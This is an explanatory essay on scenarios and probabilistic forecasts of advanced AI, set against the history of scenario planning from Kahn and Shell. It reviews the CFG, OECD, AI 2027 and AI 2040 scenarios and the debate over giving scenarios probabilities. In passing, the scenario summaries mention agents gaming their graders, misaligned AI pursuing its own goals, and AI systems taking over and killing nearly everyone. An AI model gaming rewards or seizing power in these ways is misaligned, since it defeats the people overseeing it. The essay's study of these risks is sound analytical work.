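# Scenarios and dated forecasts in assessing advanced AI

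## What a scenario claims and what a dated forecast claims

People make claims about the future of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two forms. A *scenario* is a connected account of how events could unfold from stated assumptions, with or without a probability attached. A *dated forecast* gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a stated time, or a probability distribution over possible dates. Planners and researchers use both to prepare for systems that do not exist yet, and readers often mistake one for the other.

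A scenario about the automation of AI research describes how it could happen and in what order, but gives no probability. For example, a company builds an AI system that writes most of the company's code. The company sets thousands of copies to work on its next model, at first running experiments that people have designed and later designing them too. The next model does research better than the last one did, the human staff can't keep up with the results, and within a year they only read summaries. A dated forecast on the same subject might be that there is a 25% chance that AI systems will have automated AI research by the end of 2027. This gives a probability and a deadline but doesn't describe how the automation would happen.

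Both examples rest on an AI milestone, a defined level of ability or use that AI systems have yet to reach. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human review, lists eight definitions, from systems that do most economically valuable work to systems that change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Another milestone, automated AI research, gets special attention because it could speed up progress. An AI system that could do the work of AI researchers would help to build its successor, which would do that work better, and progress could accelerate with each round. Writers on the subject call the period of fast growth that they expect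 to follow *takeoff*. The RAND study reports that in an influential 2023 model by Tom Davidson, assumptions about the speed of automation largely determine whether the transition is gradual or the gains come in a short burst. Most scenarios and forecasts of advanced AI therefore depend on when AI systems take over AI research and how much faster progress becomes afterwards.

### What would make each one wrong

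If a forecaster gives a 25% chance that people will no longer run AI research by the end of 2027, neither outcome refutes the forecast. The forecaster gave a 75% chance that people would still run it, and events with a 25% chance happen one time in four. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can fail outright on a single event. A long record can show that a forecaster is wrong. If half of the events to which they gave a 25% chance happen, their probabilities are too low. (The match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called *calibration*.) A critic can also challenge the 25% in advance by pointing to evidence that the forecaster missed.

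A story offered only as something that could happen is wrong if one step could not follow from the step before, if two parts contradict each other, or if a starting assumption is false. It is not wrong just because 2027 ends without the event. If those thousands of copies would need more chips than any company could buy, for example, the story fails even if somebody automates AI research by another route. The forecast covers every route to the event, while the story covers only one, so a person who gives 25% to the event by the end of 2027 cannot consistently give more than 25% to any particular story that ends with it by then.

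The author of such a story asserts that the scenario is *plausible*, meaning that it is coherent and could happen, but does not say how likely it is. A future with one chance in five and a future with one chance in a thousand can both be plausible. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes two camps. Scenario planners hold that there are too many possible futures to judge them by anything except plausibility, while forecasters believe that they can calculate odds. Planners have long disputed whether a scenario should also carry a probability.

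A forecast, unlike a story, needs *resolution criteria*, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. "AI systems will have automated AI research" is too vague because it leaves unclear whether it counts if people still choose the questions, whether one company is enough, and who checks. A usable version might be "By 31 December 2027, at least one AI company will state in a published document that AI systems carried out nine in ten of its research projects that year, from first idea to write-up, without human help." Forecasters test such wording by asking whether a clairvoyant who could see the whole future would be able to answer the question without asking what it means.

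That precision means a question can resolve "no" even though the event it was meant to capture has happened, for example if a company automates its research and keeps quiet. Narrow questions can also bias the forecast dates. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where large numbers of people post probabilities, have to choose targets that somebody can verify. Sarma and colleagues argue that these targets are easier to reach than AGI in the broad sense, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from expert surveys.

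The choice of target matters just as much in the surveys. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the RAND team cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap may be reasonable, since employers have to adopt a capability before it replaces anyone, but the team also treats it as evidence that answers depend on how the question is framed. In the team's example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

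A *conditional forecast* is the probability of an event if a stated condition is met. Suppose a forecaster gives automated AI research by the end of 2027 a 40% chance if governments leave the leading companies alone and a 10% chance if they restrict them, and thinks the two cases equally likely. The overall probability is the average of the two, which is the 25% from before. The conditional forecast is more useful to a government because it bears on a choice the government has to make. Sarma and colleagues likewise object that an unconditional 20% forecast gives an official little idea of whether a given policy would change the outcome. But governments might restrict the companies because progress had become alarming, and then the gap between 40% and 10% would not measure the effect of the restriction. Also, if the condition is never met, nobody can score the forecast.

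Drawing on his work on more than 100 scenario projects, Millett (2009) says in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that all forecasts, and scenarios especially, are conditional because they rest on assumptions, many of them unspoken. This is a looser sense of "conditional" than the strict one, in which a forecaster names the condition and puts a number on what follows.

### Where the two practices come from

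Scenario planning began with Herman Kahn, a military strategist at RAND in the 1950s. Planners for nuclear war had no past cases to count, so Kahn wrote hypothetical ones. According to Millett, he laid out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union and convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some of them desirable. According to Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word "scenario", a film term that Hollywood had since replaced with "screenplay", and Kahn reportedly liked it because it emphasized storytelling over forecasting.

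*The Use of Scenarios*, a text from the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn founded in the 1960s, sets out his approach. It describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation, and which "is not used as a predictive device". A scenario stimulates and disciplines the imagination, forces the analyst to work through details that abstract argument would skip, and supplies artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. The text treats plausibility as a great virtue but warns analysts not to limit themselves to the most plausible or probable behaviour, because history tends to produce sequences that most observers would have found implausible beforehand.

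Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, brought the method into business, and Wack's work at Shell in 1972 made it famous. Kahn had used "scenario" to mean a path, but Millett writes that Wilson and Wack used it to mean one of several alternative end states, however the world might get there. Wilson described four futures for the American consumer market by 1980, and Wack described two for international oil to the year 2000. *Scenario planning*, an overview on the web forum LessWrong, repeats the claim that the exercise helped Shell cope with the oil shock of the 1970s better than its competitors. That may be true, but one company's success is weak evidence for a method.

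Both meanings are still in use. *Global-Change Scenarios*, an American government report on climate research, defines a scenario as a description of potential future conditions, written to inform decisions under uncertainty. This is closer to Wack's meaning than to Kahn's. Spaniol and Rowland reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and concluded that the field's well-known confusion over the term is overstated. They found a common core, in which a scenario is a possible and plausible story or narrative description of outside forces in the future, prepared as one of a set of meaningful alternatives.

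Probability forecasting has different origins. The simplest way to get a number is to ask experts, and surveys of AI researchers typically ask for the date by which a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. The respondents know the technology, but none has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it has not happened yet. Philip Tetlock, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, studied forecasters' track records through tournaments in which many people put probabilities on the same precisely worded questions. The organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) credits these tournaments with identifying the best human predictors. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts from the tournaments to examine whether more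 precise probabilities are more accurate.

Scoring of this kind needs questions that resolve soon, but the big questions about AI may take decades to resolve. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an event without precedent. The tournaments are stronger evidence that some people forecast well than that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive.

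### Three kinds of scenario

Scenarios themselves make quite different kinds of claims. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts them by whether the user wants to know what can happen, what will happen, or how to reach a chosen target. In writing about AI, these correspond to exploratory, best-guess and normative scenarios.

An *exploratory* scenario, the kind Kahn and Wack wrote, describes what could happen. The opening story would be exploratory if it were presented alongside others, such as one in which AI systems write all the code but people still supply the research ideas, and one in which the company runs out of chips. The author need not expect any of these stories to come true, so saying that one probably won't is not an objection to it.

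A *best-guess* scenario describes what the author expects, so it can be judged, at least in part, as a prediction. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) present their month-by-month story of superhuman AI as their best guess and give their goal as "predictive accuracy". Börjeson and colleagues concede that Kahn would not have called a prediction a "scenario", but they allow the usage because so many practitioners have adopted it. A best guess is the path the author thinks likelier than any other told in the same detail, but it may still be improbable as a whole if events can branch at many points. Kokotajlo and his co-authors themselves say that theirs is one of many possible futures.

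A *normative* scenario describes what should happen. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published one called *AI 2040* in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, and their deal delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan and considers it plausible enough to aim for, but does not expect governments to carry it out. It does predict that the deal would have the effects described in the story. The project would therefore be wrong if the two governments signed and the consequences looked nothing like the story, but not if 2029 passed without an agreement.

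One document can make more than one kind of claim. AI 2027 has two endings. Its authors wrote the second, in which the companies slow down, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

### The likeliest year and the median year

An author who writes a best-guess scenario has to put each event in a particular year, and the obvious choice is the most likely year. That year can be a poor summary of what the author believes. Here is an invented forecast for the automation of AI research.

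| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 9% | 61% |
| 2031 | 7% | 68% |
| 2032 | 6% | 74% |
| Later or never | 26% | – |

The *mode* is the single most likely date, here 2027 with 20%. The last row is bigger, but it combines every year after 2032 with the possibility that the event never happens. The *median* is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The running total passes 50% during 2029, so the median is 2029. A forecaster with these numbers can correctly say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that there is a 75% chance the event will not have happened by the end of 2027.

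Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape. The event cannot come earlier than today, but it can come decades late or not at all, so the median date is later than the mode. An average date doesn't help, because outcomes in which the event never happens have no date to average.

The median and the mode can also move separately. If the forecaster shifts three percentage points from 2029 to the last row, the running total for 2029 drops to 49%, the median moves to 2030, and the mode stays at 2027. Someone who followed only the most likely year would think the forecaster had not changed their mind.

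AI 2027's title caused this problem. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

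## Building a scenario of advanced AI

People who write scenarios of advanced AI mostly use one of two procedures. Planners who want a set of futures list what they are unsure about, combine the possible outcomes, and write a story for each combination worth keeping. Authors who want a single future start from the present and write forward, one period at a time. A set suits exploratory work, since none of the stories has to be the likely one. Writing forward suits a best guess or a normative scenario, whose author has to show that each recommended step could follow from the one before.

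### Crossing the uncertainties

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, developed a set of scenarios for policymakers called *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 uncertain drivers of AI development, each important enough to change a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should say. It then looked for drivers that were as independent as possible, because combining two that always move together produces no more scenarios than using one. It dropped public backlash against AI because backlash works mainly through other drivers, for example by making a treaty more likely. It also dropped job losses because they mostly result from how well AI systems can work alone.

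Nine drivers survived. Five concern the technology:

- whether AI agents can reliably do common office tasks
- whether they can speed up AI research at least threefold
- whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse
- whether developers know how to make very capable systems share their goals (the problem of *alignment*)
- whether a very large model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download the learned numbers that make it work

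The other four concern competition and cooperation:

- whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one
- whether any single developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else
- whether both governments have launched big national projects to win
- whether at least 20 countries have signed a binding agreement to restrict development

The team treated each driver as a yes-or-no question, so there were 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

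The 512 combinations were too many to write a story for each, so the team discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It examined the drivers in pairs and triples, which saves work because ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of all the combinations.

One of its rules excludes a contradictory pair of answers. An American developer that is a year ahead of everyone else can't also be less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. The team allowed that pair only where an international agreement exists, in which case a multinational project could hold the lead. Read literally, though, the rule also excludes a future in which a Chinese company leads the world by a year.

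Another rule excluded every future with an escalating US–China race but no automated AI research. The team argued that governments would not make AI a security priority without such automation. But governments act on what they expect, so both could invest heavily in a race even if the technology later disappoints them. The team also left out futures where powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. Finally, it excluded alignment failures in futures where AI never automates research, since weaker systems pose less of a threat.

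Together, those four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team then used judgement to narrow these to about ten, grouping similar futures and asking whether changing a driver would change what a policymaker should learn from the story.

The team then wrote each story year by year. Stories with similar beginnings shared the same text until an event separated them. Twenty outside experts, none with direct ties to industry, commented on the drafts. In an early draft, the team assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Reviewers suggested that states might settle into a long rivalry instead, so the team wrote both endings. It considered giving each story a likelihood but decided against it.

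The published version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, groups its scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or spread among competitors. Each of the five core scenarios has two endings. The growth rates below are the team's starting assumptions for how much more computing power the largest training run uses each year. The team chose them to fit the scenarios and lowered them for later years.

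| Core scenario | Starting growth per year | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5× | AI settles into modest, widely shared uses; or open-weight models feed a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | 3× | AI agents drive growth at workers' expense; or a few firms become too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | 3.25× | Progress continues under control; or a pause gives way to renewed competition |
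| Arms Race | 3.25× | War over Taiwan; or a lasting rivalry |
| Take-off | 3.5× | AI systems gather power for themselves; or many developers share the lead |

In the Plateau family, AI companies run short of good training data by 2026. They train agents by trial and error, with software that grades each attempt, but the agents often learn to get good grades without doing the task. An economic downturn cuts off funding. Early in 2027, the leading company bets on one last training run, with five times the computing power of any public model.

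In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares crash, and people spend the next two years finding better uses for the AI they already have. In the other, the run works. A rival releases a comparable open-weight model, outsiders strip out its safeguards, and hackers use it to attack companies and local governments. Progress slows there too, but because of the attacks and the reaction to them, so a technical ceiling explains only one of these two Plateau endings.

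### Varying only the speed

A set of scenarios can also be built from a single uncertainty. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) varied the speed of AI progress in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries). They reviewed the research, interviewed experts, and listed factors that could speed up or slow progress, such as whether larger models keep getting better and whether companies can get enough chips, data and electricity. They then wrote four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They judged all four plausible and gave none a probability.

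Hobbs and colleagues made the speeds concrete with measurements from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR reports a *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. For the stalled scenario, they assumed that the horizon would double once more and then stop growing, which gives four hours for software tasks in 2030. For the slower scenario, they assumed that each doubling would take 30% longer than the one before, which gives two days. If growth continues at the current rate, the horizon reaches 24 days. In the accelerating scenario, AI systems can handle digital work of any length.

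They also wrote out the reasons for and against these scenarios and looked for historical precedents. They chose passenger aircraft as the precedent for a stall, because their speed rose quickly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots due to the sound barrier and rising drag.

A single speed can't describe AI that advances quickly in one field and slowly in another. The four main scenarios assume that language, vision, robotics and other abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to each other. Hobbs and colleagues relaxed that assumption in eight shorter variants. In one, called Forgetful AI, systems become more creative but remain bad at learning from experience. In another, AI does well on computer-based tasks but poorly in the physical world.

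Where the scenarios from the OECD, the Centre for Future Generations and AI 2027 agree, it is partly because some of the same people worked on them. The OECD's range looks much like the Centre's, but the Centre lists Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD's scenarios, as contributors to its own review. The Centre also consulted Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and used AI 2027's projections of computing power as an upper bound.

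### Writing forward from the present

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027, published in April 2025, one period at a time. They began with the period up to mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. A second draft is useful because an author who reaches 2027 may find that the events there depend on something the first draft left out of 2026, such as the start of construction on a data centre.

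The authors extrapolated trends to get many of the scenario's quantities. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Its model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ calculations to train, 200 times as many as the real GPT-4. Trends in computing power can't be used to predict what a government does when it discovers that a rival has stolen a model, so for choices of that kind the authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, wargames in which players take the parts of companies and governments and decide what to do next. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable.

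In the story, AI agents in 2025 are impressive but unreliable, and few people outside some professions use them much. OpenBrain builds enormous data centres and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In 2027 its systems overtake its best programmers and then its best researchers, while China steals one of the models and stays close behind. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that the newest system is pursuing its own goals. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the system for fear of losing to China, and the system's successors eventually take over and kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, which TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises, the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers, and switches to systems whose reasoning people can read. These lead to a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials.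 This AI negotiates with China's misaligned AI, offering it resources in space.

AI 2027 says it was written without a particular ending in mind. The race ending came first, and the slowdown branch went through several drafts of its own. Because the stated goal was predictive accuracy, the scenario had to put dates and numbers on events that a planner writing an exploratory scenario could leave vague. AI 2027 calls this task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It presents the attempt as worthwhile anyway, partly because concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

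Kokotajlo's team also had some reason to think the method could work. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he had written a shorter scenario running to 2026. By the team's account, it got many things wrong but predicted broad export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. That is encouraging, but it is one author's record, and his own team picked the examples.

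A group that can't spend months on a scenario can use a smaller version of the procedure. In a 2024 workshop described in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, each participant wrote a five-stage story from the present to superintelligence, then discussed and revised it in a group of three. Reviewers considered, among other questions, what their median date for superintelligence would be if they had seen the story come true up to a given stage.

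That question can show where people disagree. Suppose an author's third stage ends in 2027 with AI writing nearly all software, and superintelligence follows in 2029. A reviewer who assumes everything through stage three happens might still give a median of 2040 for superintelligence. They then know that they disagree about what happens after AI takes over programming, and they can stop arguing about whether it will. The reviewer's answer is also a conditional forecast, which gives the group dates to compare.

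### Writing towards a recommended future

AI 2040: Plan A uses the same period-by-period form for a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026 and named Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, another author of AI 2027, among its six authors. The plan's main proposals are to slow AI research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power over more companies and countries. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so that each can take time over safety without fearing that the other will cut corners and pull ahead.

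The deal in Plan A holds back new algorithms in particular, but the supply of computing power keeps growing, so AI development is far from halted. According to a footnote quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement, the world economy grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. The project also sketched Plan S, a much longer stop. The blogger hardlyworking1 writes in *Executive summary* that the project's main worry about a complete stop is that treaties don't last. If the treaty collapsed after thirty years, the race would start again, perhaps in worse conditions than a managed approach to superintelligence would have offered.

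Before releasing the plan, the AI Futures Project had explained why it would write a policy as a story. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for managing AGI fail once somebody tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better. In the discussion under the project's announcement, for example, one reader wanted governments to stop researchers from publishing advances in AI, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another reader asked what would happen once somebody found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, since both governments would know about it and either could use it in secret. The first reader conceded that this would still be very bad, but defended the restrictions as a way to gain time.

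A recommendation is also harder to interpret when it is written as a story. The authors include some events because they want them to happen and others because they think governments would insist on them. A reader who dislikes an event can't always tell why it was included.

### How each procedure fails, and what to check

The axes used to organise a set of scenarios can leave out an important factor. The Centre for Future Generations organises its set around two questions, neither of which is whether AI systems share their developers' goals, even though control over AI is at stake in one of the endings. The nine underlying drivers do include this factor, so the omission mainly affects readers who work from the diagram. The Centre also warns that the two dimensions are "not precisely defined".

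The nine drivers have gaps too. The team removed a Chinese move against Taiwan from its list, reasoning that it would act through chip supplies and the arms race, but then had to bring an invasion back as a turning point in one of the Arms Race endings. An axis can also combine two things that should be separate. The British government's 2023 set treated AI adoption and job losses as one uncertainty, which makes it awkward to describe a country where everyone uses AI and few people lose work. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separated them after peer reviewers commented.

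A planner can check for a missing axis by taking two futures that fall in the same place on the diagram and asking whether a government would prepare for them differently. The two Plateau endings fail this test because a government facing cheap, harmless AI needs help with adoption, while one facing automated hacking needs better cyber defences. Neither the speed of progress nor the number of leading companies determines which it will face. Recent surprises can also reveal a missing axis. Competitive open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared while the Centre was still working, and the team had to write a new ending for Take-off to include a world with many leading developers.

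When a set of scenarios runs from slow to fast, the position of the middle one depends on which extremes the set includes. If the set gives no probabilities, readers tend to supply their own and see the middle scenario as the sensible forecast. The OECD's stalled scenario stops at software tasks of four hours. The Government Office for Science reports that METR's measurement had already reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Progress could still stall from that higher level, but the slow end of the range needs a new number, and the middle of the old range would now be closer to the bottom of the new one.

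The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* deliberately left out any largely benign future. This keeps readers alert, but it also stops them from asking whether an expensive precaution would be wasted if things went well. The 2026 set of five scenarios adds such a future as its third, with a boom, many new jobs and people still supervising most work.

A better way to check whether readers are just picking the middle scenario is to add another scenario at one end and ask them to choose again. Readers who move from the old middle to the new one were choosing by position, since a reader who expects slow progress because of a chip shortage, for example, has no reason to move.

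A scenario that follows a single path also hides its alternatives. AI 2027 splits only once, late in the story, over whether to race or slow down. Both endings share the same assumptions about many other questions, including who leads, how closely China follows, and whether governments step in earlier. A reader may wrongly conclude that the decision to race or slow down is the only one that matters.

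AI 2040 has more branches, but one of its authors said in the AI Futures Project's discussion that he wrote the alternative plans in less detail and left them without a definite outcome. Plan A may therefore look more workable than Plan S partly because the team worked it out further. One commenter noted that no version has the American government take over the AI companies, and hardlyworking1 wanted more on what happens if AI progress is slower than the authors expect.

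Scenario writers can check how much an ending depends on each event by stopping at the end of each period, writing down the strongest alternative to what just happened, and following it for one more period. In AI 2027, for example, the alternative might be that China fails to steal the model. If OpenBrain would then no longer feel enough pressure to keep using a system it distrusts, the race ending depends on the theft, and the writers should say so where the theft occurs. Writers are poorly placed to do this check alone because they have already chosen the path they find most convincing. Kokotajlo and his co-authors planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and the workshop's groups of three would produce alternatives for less money.

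## Deciding whether a scenario should carry a probability

The Centre for Future Generations and the OECD's team left probabilities off their scenarios, following a custom that spread from Royal Dutch Shell. Some early planners did use probabilities. Millett reports that Ian Wilson's team at General Electric put rough ones on its four futures, and that Wilson stopped doing so once he was working with Shell's planners. Much of the disagreement since then has been about how probabilities affect readers.

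### Why many planners leave the number out

Pierre Wack argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are often about right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will look much like today, and in most years it does, so managers learn to rely on them. The forecasts then fail when conditions change sharply, which is when managers most need them. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack wanted managers to understand the forces that drive events, so that they would recognise a change when it came. He didn't think hiring more forecasters would help.

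Pierre Wack thought assigning probabilities was too much like forecasting. According to Millett, one of Wack's associates remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* quotes his view that good scenarios describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world". A 20% fall and a 40% fall in AI companies' shares next year are different outcomes in the same world, while a future in which governments own those companies is a different world. A planner who gives that future a 4% probability may never consider how it would work.

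*Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2016) cites Michael Jefferson, once Shell's chief economist, who recalled that the company deliberately left probabilities out of its scenarios in the 1970s. Shell's planners thought they had seen participants focus on the numbers and lose interest in futures that seemed unlikely but could have done great damage. In principle, this is a misuse of probabilities, since a 5% chance of a huge loss can matter more than a 50% chance of a small one. People may well make that mistake, but the evidence that they do is one company's recollection.

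Derbyshire's own argument rests on the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle. If someone tosses a coin a thousand times, the tosses are similar enough to count together, and the frequency of heads is a guide to the next thousand. Shackle contrasted this with what he called a crucial decision, which changes the circumstances in which it is made. A state that builds a new weapon provokes its rivals into building their own, and it never faces the original choice again. A government that launches a national project to win an AI race is in the same position, with no series of similar cases to count.

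Defenders of probability usually answer that a probability can express a degree of belief. A forecaster who says 30% is stating the odds she would accept, which doesn't require repeated trials. Shackle had a second objection, which also applies to degrees of belief. The probabilities of a full set of rival outcomes must add up to 100%. Suppose a planner gives 50% to gradual AI progress, 30% to a stall and 20% to a fast takeoff, and then thinks of a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips. To give the war 10%, she has to take ten points from the other three, although she has learned nothing new about them. Derbyshire argues that for crucial decisions nobody can complete the list of outcomes, so the probabilities are always open to this kind of revision.

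Shackle's alternative was to measure disbelief. The planner rates how surprised she would be if each future came about, from "not at all" to "astonished". The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so she can add a fifth future without changing the ratings of the other four. To choose a policy, she picks the gain and the loss under each option that most draw her attention, based on their size and how surprising they would be, and then compares the pairs. For the national AI project, the gain might be a long lead in a technology that every country needs, and the loss might be a rival project that sets off a war.

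The adding-up problem seems less serious than Derbyshire makes it. The planner could have kept back 15% for futures she hadn't thought of and taken the war's probability from that reserve. Shackle objected that such a reserve only admits that the list is incomplete. That is true, and its size is a guess, but the admission is honest. If she kept nothing back, she had overestimated the probabilities of the other three futures, and lowering them corrects the error. The surprise scale also has a weakness. If none of the four futures would surprise her and she can prepare for only two, the scale doesn't help her choose between a likely loss and an equally large one that is merely possible.

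To make reasoning about possibility stricter, the philosopher Gregor Betz asks in *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), which draws on climate prediction, what somebody has to show before calling an outcome possible. On one standard, an outcome counts as possible only after somebody has shown that it fits with what we know. On the other, it counts as possible until somebody shows that it doesn't fit. Nobody may be able to show either for a story in which AI systems go from helping researchers to replacing them within a month. A planner using the first standard would then leave the story out, while one using the second would have to prepare for it. *Understanding “plausibility”* reports no consensus on what plausibility means or how to apply it, so a planner who avoids probabilities still has to explain which standard they use.

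### Why others want one

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) argue in *A Better Crystal Ball* that no government can afford to prepare for every scenario, which is the obvious advice when none has a probability. By one estimate they cite, the United States spends $1.25 trillion a year on national security, and COVID-19 still caught it unprepared. They also discuss four futures that RAND wrote for China in 2050, in which the country triumphs, rises, stagnates or implodes. A range that wide gives a strategist little to act on. The OECD's range, from a stall to rapid acceleration, has the same problem.

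People rank scenarios even when no probabilities are attached. In Millett's experience, planning teams and executives come to favour the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to be the ones that suit the company's habits and hopes. Asking for probabilities makes them consider likely futures they dislike and give reasons that colleagues can challenge.

Planners who say that all their scenarios are equally likely have assigned probabilities, even if they didn't mean to. If four such scenarios cover everything that could happen, each has a probability of 25%. The overview *Scenario planning* notes that some guides tell planners to pick scenarios of roughly equal probability, or at least to avoid tenfold differences. Planners can't follow that advice without first estimating the probabilities. Wack described one family of Shell's 1972 scenarios as the most likely outcome.

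Some planners assign probabilities from the start. The Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation where Millett worked, listed up to 24 factors for each project and gave each factor two to four possible outcomes by a target year. Experts estimated a starting probability for every outcome, then filled in a grid showing how much each outcome would raise or lower the chance of every other. Software used the grid to move each outcome's probability towards 0 or 1. Sets of outcomes that repeatedly occurred together became the scenarios, and each scenario's probability was based on how often it appeared. For AI, one cell might record how far a binding international agreement would reduce the chance of an arms race. The results depend entirely on the experts' guesses, but a critic can find the guess she disagrees with and change it.

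A number also lets other people score the author, which they can't do with a claim that a story is plausible. In *Claim*, VipulNaik (2014) preferred scenarios to quantitative forecasts for AI. He accepted that forecasts are easier to score but denied that this makes them rigorous. He argued that experts who haven't thought about a question will give dates with fake precision if someone calls and asks for them, whereas asking for a detailed scenario may force them to work out how its parts connect. He still wanted people to record forecasts for the near and medium term. One commenter asked why he wouldn't do both.

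His essay also quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who used numbers without claiming much precision. Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2013 that nobody should be 70% confident that human-level AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. This implies more than a 30% chance that human-level AI takes at least 30 years and more than a 30% chance that it arrives within 100.

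The objection that numerical probabilities are falsely precise has mostly failed for short-range questions. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the tournament forecasts to the coarse categories that intelligence analysts use, such as "likely" and "very likely", the forecasts became less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained real information.

Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing when they look three to five years ahead. Experts were also badly overconfident in Tetlock's earlier research, where events they called certain happened only 80% of the time. But long-range accuracy depends partly on the subject. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* scored judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get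 nuclear weapons, but had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where expertise hadn't helped at short range. This suggests that people can put useful odds on some questions about the distant future. It is unclear whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or borders in this respect, and expertise in building AI may not be expertise in predicting it.

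Several commentators on Scoblic and Tetlock's article remained unconvinced. They distinguished risk, which people can quantify, from uncertainty, which people perhaps can't. In their 2021 reply, Tetlock and Scoblic still held that planners should combine stories with probabilities.

### What each detail costs

Suppose a story about AI has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. If each step has a 90% chance, the whole story has a 43% chance. An author can therefore think every step is likely and also think the whole story probably won't happen. Adding detail can only lower the probability, even though it makes the story more convincing.

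Wack applied this arithmetic to the expectations of Shell's managers in 1972. Many of them expected oil supply to keep growing with demand, so his team wrote out what that would take and called the result the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was that every oil province would yield the reserves the scenario required of it. Shell's staff gave each province a 30% chance of doing so, but only a very small chance that they all would. (With four independent provinces, it would be under 1%.) The second miracle was that the producing countries would pump as much as their customers wanted, and the third was that no war or accident would interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity to make up for it. Steady growth, which the managers had considered the safe assumption, depended on as many conditions as a crisis scenario would.

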